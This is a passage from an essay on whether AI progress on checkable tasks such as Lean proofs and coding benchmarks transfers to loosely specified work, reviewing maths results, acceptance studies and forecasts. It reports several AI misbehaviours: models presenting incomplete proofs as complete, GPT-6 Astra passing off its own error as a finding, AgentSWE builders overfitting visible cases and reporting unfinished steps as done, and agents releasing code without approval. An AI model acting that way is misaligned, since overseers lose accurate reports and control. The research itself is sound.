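The tasks further down the table are more ambitious, but not steadily harder to check. In the programming language Lean, a person or a model can write out every step of a proof so that a program can test whether each step follows from the ones before. Proving a great conjecture in Lean is therefore a verifiable task, unlike writing a two-page contest proof in English. Experts still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they meant, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

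### Right answers without proofs

In early 2025, the best reasoning models scored close to the maximum on AIME, an American contest that requires only numerical answers. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires complete proofs. They began within hours of the problems' release, so the first models tested could not have trained on them. Each model attempted all six problems four times. Four experts with olympiad experience marked the attempts, with two marking each problem independently. The maximum total score was 42 points.

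Seven of the eleven models averaged 2.0 points or less. The best, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3. Both earned nearly all their points on the two easiest problems. The updated DeepSeek model came out after the contest, so the Gemini score is less likely to be inflated by training on the problems.

The mistakes suggest that training on final answers gave the models habits that hurt their proofs. Models checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held, which often gives the right final answer but is not a proof. They called crucial steps trivial. They also boxed answers when nobody had asked them to, because developers use the box to find the answer they will reward. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly found that every even number met the condition, then boxed only 2. The models almost always presented their proofs as complete,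 whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

Petrov and colleagues also asked three models to mark the same proofs, and gave them the marking scheme, a correct solution and a sample evaluation. The table shows average marks for the four models that the experts marked highest and the seven they marked lowest.

| Grader | Four best models | Other seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 10.0 | 1.5 |
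| o4-mini | 13.7 | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| o3-mini | 19.9 | 18.1 |

Using o3-mini's marks as a reward would have given good proofs almost no advantage over bad ones. The newer o4-mini distinguished good proofs from bad much better, although it gave inflated marks to solutions by OpenAI's models. Even when given a correct solution, model graders in early 2025 were only starting to be usable.

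### Gold medals in July 2025

Four months after the USAMO, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Both models wrote full proofs in ordinary language and scored 35 of 42 points. IMO coordinators marked Google's solutions, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, presented the result as progress on tasks that are hard to verify, since the proofs run to pages and take experts hours to grade. If so, it suggested that reinforcement learning could work for much more than final answers. Sceptics replied that contest proofs are a poor example of hard-to-verify work, because experts nearly always agree on whether a proof is correct, and anyone can in principle settle a dispute by translating the proof into a formal language. Contest proofs are slow to check, as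 Brown said, but their quality doesn't depend on taste, so success with them is weak evidence about work where competent judges disagree.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave different accounts of what had caused the improvement. OpenAI said that it had used general-purpose reinforcement learning rather than a narrow method built for the contest, which leaves open whether it had rewarded proofs during training. Google DeepMind said that it had trained its model with reinforcement learning that could make use of theorem-proving data, and had given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints on IMO problems. Its gold medal is therefore not clear evidence that training on final answers transfers to writing proofs.

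Some of the improvement may have needed no further training. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* that the public model could solve five of the six problems when they had it repeatedly check and correct its own proofs. The same model had averaged 10.3 points on the USAMO. The contests and the marking differed, but the size of the gap suggests that the model could often find proofs it failed to produce in a single attempt.

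### First Proof

Contest problems have short solutions that their setters already know. A group of mathematicians created First Proof to test models on problems from research, because they doubted that AI companies' benchmarks reflected what mathematicians care about. In a pilot round in February 2026, the companies' unreleased systems did far better than their public models.

*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the second round admitted only publicly available models. The organisers collected ten problems from many areas of mathematics and paid experts to mark the answers over two days at Harvard. A proof passed if it needed only minor revisions, the standard that journals commonly use. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five problems, and the best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven. The counts are uncertain because some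 answers were borderline.

The winning system used the same ChatGPT model at its core. When that model got stuck, it could query a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini. The two extra solutions therefore came from more checking and persistence at answer time, at significant cost, rather than from new training of the core model. With only ten problems, a difference of two could also be luck.

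The models typically solved problems by finding obscure references and persistently trying well-known techniques. In one case, the people who posed the problem had already thought of the strategy that worked but had found it too tedious to carry out. The models also produced many bad proofs, which experts had to sort from the good ones. One of the organisers called the grading a painful and thankless task.

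### Open problems and where the ideas came from

In some early reports of AI solving open problems, the AI had only found solutions that were already published. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields Medallist, recalls in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) that this was true of many "solutions" to problems posed by Paul Erdős. By May 2026, literature search could no longer explain all such results. Gowers had watched ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produce research of doctoral standard in about an hour, with no serious mathematical input from a person.

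In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), Gowers called them extraordinarily impressive but noticed that the most famous AI results so far had nearly all been examples or counterexamples. One was the first construction of a non-sofic group, which experts had sought for years. A solver looking for an example needs only one object that works and can keep guessing until they find it. Experts were often amazed by these solutions at first, then saw that the approach was not very novel and that a specialist with the right small hint could have found it.

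Making many attempts at a problem is much more useful when there is a reliable way to check them. If a model succeeds once in 200 attempts on average, a thousand attempts will include at least one success more than 99% of the time. A program can pick out the correct proofs if they are written in Lean, but if they are in English, someone has to find about five correct proofs among a thousand. A list of solved problems therefore shows what models can do with many attempts and a good filter, which may be far more than they can do in a typical attempt.

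The autumn results were harder to explain as lucky examples. On September 8, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem that asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the debate that followed over how much people and machines had each contributed. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress with Levent Alpöge on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The checking is less contentious. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI wrote out its results fully in Lean, while Buckmaster held one result back because its Lean verification was unfinished. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their own solution, which *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s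 most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes as stronger than OpenAI's.

The same day, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and tightly limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a standard estimate. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Alpöge's account of who did what. By this account, Alpöge steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded together in a simpler setting, and chose the corresponding setting for the real problem. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge.

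Alpöge gives one example of Claude's contribution. The proof builds on Stepanov's argument for a related problem. That argument depends on multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at a point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. The pair looked for a counterpart in a chain of "theta lifts", a construction from another part of number theory, and Claude proposed that a sum of length *X* needs a chain of length √*X*. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians, and counted tens of such moments.

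An Anthropic employee is the only source for this division of credit, but others have checked the proof itself. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that separately written tools confirmed that the conclusion matches the accepted statement in Lean's shared library, an independent rebuild reproduced the proof exactly, and several checking programs accepted it.

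The Riemann hypothesis also matters because it was the problem people had most often named in advance as a test. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who observed that one could previously ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Just before the announcement, the projected date for a solution on the forecasting site Metaculus was still 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s.

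### Solving problems as a proxy

On September 11, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medalists objected to the way AI companies were using mathematics. Terence Tao, one of the 25, published their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories accept that models can solve major problems in many fields, but hold that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim, conceptual understanding. They say the companies' race to solve famous problems as a benchmark is harming the subject. They argue that a solution used to be a sure sign of new insight, and that mathematicians then spent years simplifying it until students could learn it.

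This is a case of Goodhart's law, and it best fits the extremal variety. When only people solved such problems, they nearly always needed a new idea and had to understand it themselves. This link between solutions and insight held for all the methods anyone had seen. A system that can search thousands of routes and write millions of lines of code uses methods outside that range, so its solutions may not come with an idea that others can use.

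Several mathematicians had made related arguments. Bessis's second-best theorem, described in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), takes only a few pages to prove once the right preliminaries are in place. Most of its value lay in setting up those preliminaries, which a count of theorems leaves out. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that answers without understanding are less useful even to outsiders, because people who lack it can't work out which question they need answered.

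Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. Gowers declines to call either temperament wrong. OpenAI has given Gowers early access to its models but no payment.

Other replies appear in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, and no one person can absorb the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher,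 points out that universities and journals rewarded mathematicians for producing papers long before AI. Doğan also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain limited in other ways.

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford opposes keeping problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. Juhász thinks the goal is to increase public knowledge and understanding, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries.

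Most of this disagreement is about values. The Riemann proof is an almost complete success to someone who cares mainly about which statements are true, but a promising start to someone who wants to know why primes behave as they do. Evidence could, however, settle Doğan's doubt.

### Explanations, concepts and questions

The most striking evidence on explanation is the Riemann proof, which the model could evidently find and formalise but could not yet present to people. The proof was released without an ordinary paper, as 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams estimates is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026).

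That may not last. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively, perhaps immediately, and models may help them do it. First proofs by people are often clumsy too. A single proof also can't replace a controlled test. Researchers could run one by giving graduate students either a model's or an expert's account of a theorem and checking whether they can use the method on a new problem.

New concepts are even harder to judge. *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* (Goedecke, 2026) illustrates this with an invented "Goedecke set", the numbers whose digits add up to a prime. Anyone can define such a set in seconds, but it can take decades to learn whether a definition captures something important.

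Gowers proposes that a more immediate sign of progress would be a proof whose method is new and surprising, hard to find by accident, and natural with hindsight. His example is the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used an unexpected technique that other mathematicians quickly took up. According to Alpöge, the Riemann proof meets the first of these criteria, since it proves a general statement rather than giving a counterexample, and its key steps surprised an expert. Whether it will come to seem natural depends on the simplification, which has yet to happen.

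The main evidence on how well models choose what to pursue is again Gowers's experience, this time with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro in August. The model often proposed approaches that sounded promising until Gowers thought about them. It would also report that it had reduced the question to a narrower one, and might do so five times without visible progress. Gowers suggests that models lacked a "nose" for fruitful directions.

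Fast search can make up for poor judgement about which steps to try in short arguments, but not in long ones. If an argument takes 20 steps and each step has three plausible continuations, there are about 3.5 billion routes. Judgement that cuts the choices to an average of 1.5 per step leaves only about 3,300. Gowers suggests that training might not teach this judgement, because published proofs leave out the dead ends that mathematicians explored, and because a model that can run a huge search gains little from narrowing it.

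These impressions predate the Riemann proof by three months, and Gowers expected them to become outdated quickly. The later results make it harder to argue that models have no instinct for what is promising. They are weaker evidence that models can choose important problems, because people had identified the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem as important long before any model worked on them.

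### Did the skill generalise, or did proofs become trainable?

Models went from a few points on the USAMO to the Riemann hypothesis in 20 months. One explanation is that the reasoning they learned from final answers carried over to proofs. Another is that developers found ways to grade proofs and then trained on the grades. If the first is right, models may also get better at explaining mathematics and asking good questions without anyone finding a way to score those abilities, but if the second is right, they may not improve until developers can grade them.

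The second explanation fits the early evidence better. Models trained heavily on final answers wrote bad proofs in March 2025, and some of their faults came directly from that training. Graders then improved. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained one model to mark proofs and used the marks to reward another, which reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems. By November 2026, readers using several AI models could find problems within hours in a mathematician's long draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, written without AI.

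DeepSeek's result shows that training on graded proofs is enough to reach that level, but not that it is necessary. Even if the second explanation is right, the models must still have generalised to harder and less familiar mathematics, because nobody could have given them worked solutions to problems that no one had solved. This transfer across difficulty and subject is impressive, but like the transfer from office work to software described earlier, it is between tasks that all have a definite standard of correctness.

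Extra computation at answer time complicates both explanations. The IMO results with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the winning system in First Proof suggest that repeated attempts and checking can turn many failures into successes without retraining. Some of the apparent growth in skill could therefore come from better use of skill models already had.

Three facts about a model's training would do most to decide the matter:

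- how much of its reward came from proofs, and whether people, models or Lean did the grading
- how well a copy of the model writes proofs if it trains only on final answers
- how both versions do with the same number of attempts and the same help from checkers

A transfer ratio would divide a model's gain from training on final answers by its gain from spending the same budget on graded proofs. Suppose a model starts at 2 points on an olympiad and reaches 10 after training on final answers, or 30 after training on graded proofs. The ratio would be 8/28, or 29%, and most of the improvement would have come from being able to train on proofs directly. If training on final answers took the model to 26 instead, the ratio would be 24/28, or 86%, and generalisation would be the better explanation.

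The public record covers only parts of the first item. Google has said that it used theorem-proving data to train its 2025 model, but not how much, and DeepSeek has published its method. OpenAI has described its training as general-purpose, which could mean almost any mixture of tasks. The Lean files for the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs contain what the models produced but don't show what their developers rewarded during training. None of the companies appears to have published a comparison between a leading model and a copy trained only on final answers.

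## Tests passed and work accepted in software and office jobs

A proof checker can verify a theorem, but most paid work is finished only when someone who needs it accepts it, as when a software project's maintainers accept code or a client pays for a drawing. The most direct way to learn how much a higher benchmark score matters for such work is to compare automatic scores with people's decisions to accept or reject the same work.

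### Code that passes its tests

METR (2026) made this comparison using code that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks checked by people. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, were recruited from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out between mid-2024 and September 2025, so the results describe older models.

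Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below test scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The rejected changes had poor style, ignored the project's conventions, broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem.

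Adjusted acceptance also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. Combined with METR's unadjusted figures, this implies that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and acceptance by about 18, or roughly two-thirds of a point for each point of score. But the difference has a standard error of 5.5. It falls to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that led the field at release are counted, and in one of the three projects acceptance rose faster than the scores. This is only weak evidence that acceptance rises more slowly than test scores, though it is well established that acceptance is lower.

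Test results and acceptance didn't always improve together from one model to the next. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of changes that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60 out of 95, but acceptance hardly changed. Between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the number that passed rose only to 63, and most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't produce acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally revises a change after the maintainer comments on it, and better prompting would probably have fixed many of the style problems. The result makes an earlier METR finding, reported in 2025, slightly less surprising. Open-source developers in that trial worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models of the time could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks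 on their own.

### A judge that ranked well and measured badly

The Remote Labor Index applies a client's standard to a much wider range of work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built it from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is judged at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%.

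The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later results of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 didn't finish every project, but The Decoder puts its rate at 14.6% if the missing ones count as failures. Better models are only part of the reason for the rise. The newer agents also had up to 24 hours per project, more professional software and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5's budget was usually $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

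The same researchers tried to replace the human evaluators with an automated judge, an agent that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. They set its threshold so that it accepted about the same share of work from four earlier models as people had, 3.3%. Then they used it on two models that had not been used to set the threshold.

| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
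|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge's ranking of the models was almost the same as people's, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the average gain of the two newer models over the earlier ones was about 15 points in the judge's scores and 4 points in acceptance by people, or about a quarter of a point of acceptance for each point of automated score. This is the clearest measured case of a score and an ability rising together at very different rates.

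One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests how the judge went wrong. The brief called for a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice this, and today's agents are still weak at operating that kind of software. A judge that shares the worker's weakness will miss the mistakes the worker is most likely to make.

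### When every part has to be right

Many tests of office and software work give no credit for nearly finished work. *SWE-CoWork*, a benchmark from November 2026, gives agents 101 assignments in a simulated company. Leading agents passed about 63% of the tests but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Requiring every part to be right can by itself produce a gap of that size. An agent that gets each part right 63% of the time, independently of the others, will complete only about 6% of six-part assignments.

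If 63% is the average across assignments, the completed ones contribute at most 8 of those points, and the unfinished ones must have passed about 60% of their tests on average. Some of these may have been near misses and others far off, but allowing one small mistake would probably not be enough for the typical one to pass. The failures of Kimi K2.7 Code on DeepSWE, by contrast, were mostly near misses.

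GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the professional tasks in the Agents' Last Exam benchmark and had a mean score of 42.8% when it ran in OpenAI's Codex software, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. If a pass earns full marks, the failed tasks earned about 25% on average, so most of them were far from passing. In different software, the same model passed slightly fewer tasks (23.0%) but had a higher mean score (45.8%), so which setup ranks higher depends on whether partial credit counts.

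Epoch AI tested models on its own work and compared the share of criteria they met with whether it would accept the work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. Yet Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task.

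The figure that matters depends on how people intend to use the model. For a company that wants to hand over a task completely, meeting 65% of the criteria is a failure. An employee who wants a first draft may find the same work valuable, provided that finding and fixing the faults takes less time than starting afresh. Hong and colleagues also warn that the criteria already met may be the easy ones, so a model that meets 65% of them may be less than 65% of the way to automation.

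The task list understates progress in one respect. It no longer includes a basic chart-making task, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once models can do it, models will always fail the tasks that remain. When Epoch AI tried a smaller version of the test on one researcher's job in February, the AI had failed every task.

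### Missing facts and missing skill

An agent can also fail because nobody told it something a colleague would know. This problem is acute in benchmarks built from open-source projects. OpenAI says that the original problem reports often came from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, and that the tests were written to check one specific change. A model that solves the problem in another reasonable way can therefore fail, which makes the automatic score too low. Such cases seem to be uncommon in SWE-bench Verified, which people screened for this fault. When METR's maintainers reviewed some rejected changes, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 tasks.

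*SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) tests how agents handle missing information. It turns SWE-bench problems into 250 scenarios in which four or five agents act for different people, each with private information and a share of the authority to release the change. It separately scores the code, completion of the required review and approval steps, and respect for each person's constraints. The agents completed the review steps far more often than their code passed the tests. When the agent responsible for approval could not verify a change, some teams waited until they ran out of turns and others released the change without approval. More information might have prevented both outcomes, but most jobs also require knowing what to do when information is missing.

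Scores from simulated offices are a poor guide to absolute performance. *CoworkerBench* (2026) uses language models as coworkers, and they may be more patient and cooperative than people. It includes only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, which lowers scores, but its model judge raises them because most of its known errors were lenient.

Other failures are hard to explain by missing information. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra then presented the blanks as an important finding about the models, although its own records contained everything it needed to spot the mistake. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read, despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style.

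*AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build or improve other agents, scoring the results on cases the builder has not seen. The best average scores were 19.1 for building from scratch and 31.6 for editing. Builders tailored their work to the visible cases, delivered software that looked complete but did not run properly, and reported finishing steps that were unfinished according to their own logs. These look like failures of skill or honesty, since the builders had the requirements in writing.

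A researcher could estimate the size of each cause by running an assignment twice, once with the ordinary brief and once with every relevant fact supplied. The improvement would show the effect of missing context. Grading the second set of outputs with both strict and partial credit would show how much depends on the scoring rule, and the remaining shortfall would be the best estimate of missing ability. None of these tests does all of that, so assigning a percentage of the gap to each cause would be guesswork.

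### How fast acceptance is rising

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 have scores on several of the same tests, so the gains can be compared. Digital Applied (2026) gives their scores on SWE-bench Verified. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* gives Anthropic's figures for the hardest part of FrontierCode, where difficult code must meet the standards of a working commercial product. The odds in the last column are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

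| Test | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Gain in points | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88.6% | 95.0% | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| FrontierCode, hardest part | 13.4% | 29.3% | 15.9 | 2.7 |
| Remote Labor Index | 8.3% | 15.8% | 7.5 | 2.1 |

Which benchmark improved most depends heavily on the scale. The success rate nearly doubled on the Remote Labor Index and rose by 7% on SWE-bench Verified, but the failure rate fell by only 8% on the Remote Labor Index and by more than half on SWE-bench Verified. The three gains are similar when measured by odds, which treat successes and failures symmetrically. This is some evidence against the idea that progress is confined to old benchmarks. But the comparison covers only two models, and Fable 5 had three times the budget on the Remote Labor Index. With 240 projects, each rate on that index also has a margin of error of about 4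 points.

The Remote Labor Index also casts doubt on time horizons, a common way of forecasting such gains. This method is based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for models. The Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded no less often on projects that had taken the professional longer, and if anything slightly more often. Models failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly, but finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A horizon measured on software tasks therefore can't be converted into a date for automating freelance work.

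GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, shows that scores can depend heavily on whether a test is public. Mercor, which sells expert-made data to AI developers, wrote an extension with new tasks and compared the scores of five models.

| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's extension |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
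| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Every model did worse on the new tasks, which may be harder. But Fable 5 came last on the public tasks and first on the new ones, which greater difficulty alone would not obviously explain. It scored 5.9 points below Opus 4.8 on the public tasks and 6.4 points above it on the new ones. Developers may have prepared their other models more thoroughly for the public version. The other four models scored within 1.5 points of each other on the public tasks, so that test could hardly have ranked them reliably. Zhu found that economic benchmarks share a general factor with academic ones, but used public GDPval-style scores, so the finding may not hold in the same form for unseen tasks.

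A newer test, GDPx, leaves more room for improvement. SemiAnalysis, a research company, released it on November 1, 2026, with 206 tasks in fields where it expects leading models to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on the day of release, 12%. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%. These scores understate what the models can do, because law and finance tasks get no partial credit by default and safety filters stop some models from attempting tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Customers still can't use those models for the blocked tasks, even if the models have the ability to do them.

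Kan and colleagues also call OpenAI's latest models extremely unpleasant to work with, and suspect the cause is very heavy reinforcement learning combined with poor examples of good behaviour. This is an impression, but it concerns the model they ranked first. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch's general index.

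### Tasks the suites leave out

According to *Benchmarking Real Work*, existing tests contain too few tasks that are hard to evaluate. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that even SWE-bench Verified, one of the best coding benchmarks of its day, consisted mainly of simple bug fixes in familiar projects.

A test with too few fuzzy tasks can misstate how much models improve, as well as how often they succeed. Suppose one model succeeds at 60% of clear tasks and 20% of fuzzy ones, and its successor succeeds at 90% and 30%. On a test where one task in ten is fuzzy, the score rises by 28 percentage points, from 56% to 84%. In a job where half the tasks are fuzzy, the success rate rises by only 20 points, from 40% to 60%.

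The difference is much larger when every step of a project must succeed. If the steps are independent, the new model completes a project of four clear steps 66% of the time, but one of two clear steps and two fuzzy ones only 7% of the time. This is the essay's reason for doubting extrapolation from short software tasks to long projects, which usually involve more decisions about what to build.

Epoch AI's results support the premise, since the models did better at coding and data analysis than at designing informative experiments or picking up a style from examples. The Remote Labor Index fits less well, because success did not fall with project length, as it should have if longer projects were generally fuzzier. Freelance clients may write clear briefs even for large jobs, or success may still have been too rare for a pattern to appear. The argument also needs an estimate of how much of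 a typical job is fuzzy, and that share will differ greatly between a bookkeeper and a head of research.

Some newer benchmarks include less tidy work. *SWE Atlas* has 284 tasks in answering questions about a codebase, writing tests and reorganising existing code, with deliberately incomplete instructions. It combines automatic checks with rubrics for qualities such as maintainability. This covers a wider range of work, but the maintainability rubrics need to be compared with maintainers' decisions, as METR did for tests.

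### Anthropic's sessions

The best evidence that models are improving quickly at loosely specified work comes from Claude's developer, Anthropic, which sorted its employees' programming sessions with Claude by difficulty. In the most open-ended group, the problem has no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude succeeded in 76% of these sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one session, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take two or three days.

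The engineers were working on real problems and could supply missing facts as they went along, which may explain much of the contrast with tests that allow one attempt and no help. But a Claude model decided which sessions had succeeded, and the automated judge of freelance work shows how far such a judge can overrate newer models. Anthropic's judge had better evidence, because a session counted as a success only if the user had not needed to correct Claude. Even so, people may correct a model less because they trust it more and check less of its work.

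Anthropic also warns that changes in workload can affect the success rate in the short term. Suppose Claude solves 90% of the easier problems in the open-ended group and 20% of the harder ones. If the share of easier problems rose from 10% to 80%, the overall success rate would rise from 27% to 76% with no improvement in the model. Such a large shift is unlikely, and engineers may well have given better models harder problems, in which case the figures understate progress. Running old and new models on the same set of past problems would rule out changes in workload as an explanation.

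Anthropic reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, though not all of them agree. The earlier judgment fits METR's maintainers, who were still rejecting much of the work of a model released in September 2025. If the later one is also right, most of the gap closed within about six months, but staff impressions are weak evidence for that. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, for example, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

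Human acceptance isn't a perfect standard either. Anthropic's engineers missed bugs that later caused failures of its website. When the company ran an automated Claude reviewer over past changes to its code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of those bugs. Conducting a blind review of recent code by people and by Claude, then counting the faults that appear over the next few months, would test the claim of parity better than opinion or approval.

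## How developers, critics and forecasters argue about transfer

Studies of finished work describe models that already exist. To predict what models will be able to do in 2027, forecasters need a theory of how more training on checkable tasks will affect other abilities, and experts disagree about this. Their arguments are weaker evidence than experiments, but some of these experts have seen results that their companies don't publish, and several have made forecasts specific enough to test.

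### Breadth of training

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects reinforcement learning to generalise once it covers a wide enough range of tasks, as pretraining did. He makes the comparison in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, was trained on roughly a billion words of literary text and did not generalise well to other kinds of writing. GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on Reddit and generalised much better. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, a crude form of linear regression that it had not been taught. Reinforcement learning also began narrowly, with contest mathematics, then expanded to code and is now expanding to many other tasks.

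Widening RLVR is harder than widening pretraining data, which weakens the comparison. In pretraining, the next word in any text serves as the check on the model's guess, so developers could widen the data mostly by collecting more pages, including essays, jokes and arguments. RLVR needs a new automatic check for each kind of task, and however many checkable tasks a developer adds, the training still includes none that lack a check. GPT-2 was also more than ten times larger than GPT-1, so broader data was not the only change. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, training on broader verifiable questions slightly improved one small model's open-ended answers but did not improve those of the model that could already chat.

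Amodei counts rewards based on human preferences as usable, so training would include some hard-to-measure work. Improvement at that work would then come partly from direct training rather than transfer, and would depend on how good the judges were.

In an interview, Amodei gives a 90% chance that AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. About half of his remaining doubt is about outside shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan. The other half is about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR or writing a novel. In the bad case, models master everything verifiable and generalise a good deal, but not fully, to work that is hard to verify. Amodei thinks this unlikely because Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from verifiable tasks to others. The interview contains no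 measurements to support that, so outsiders have to rely on his judgement.

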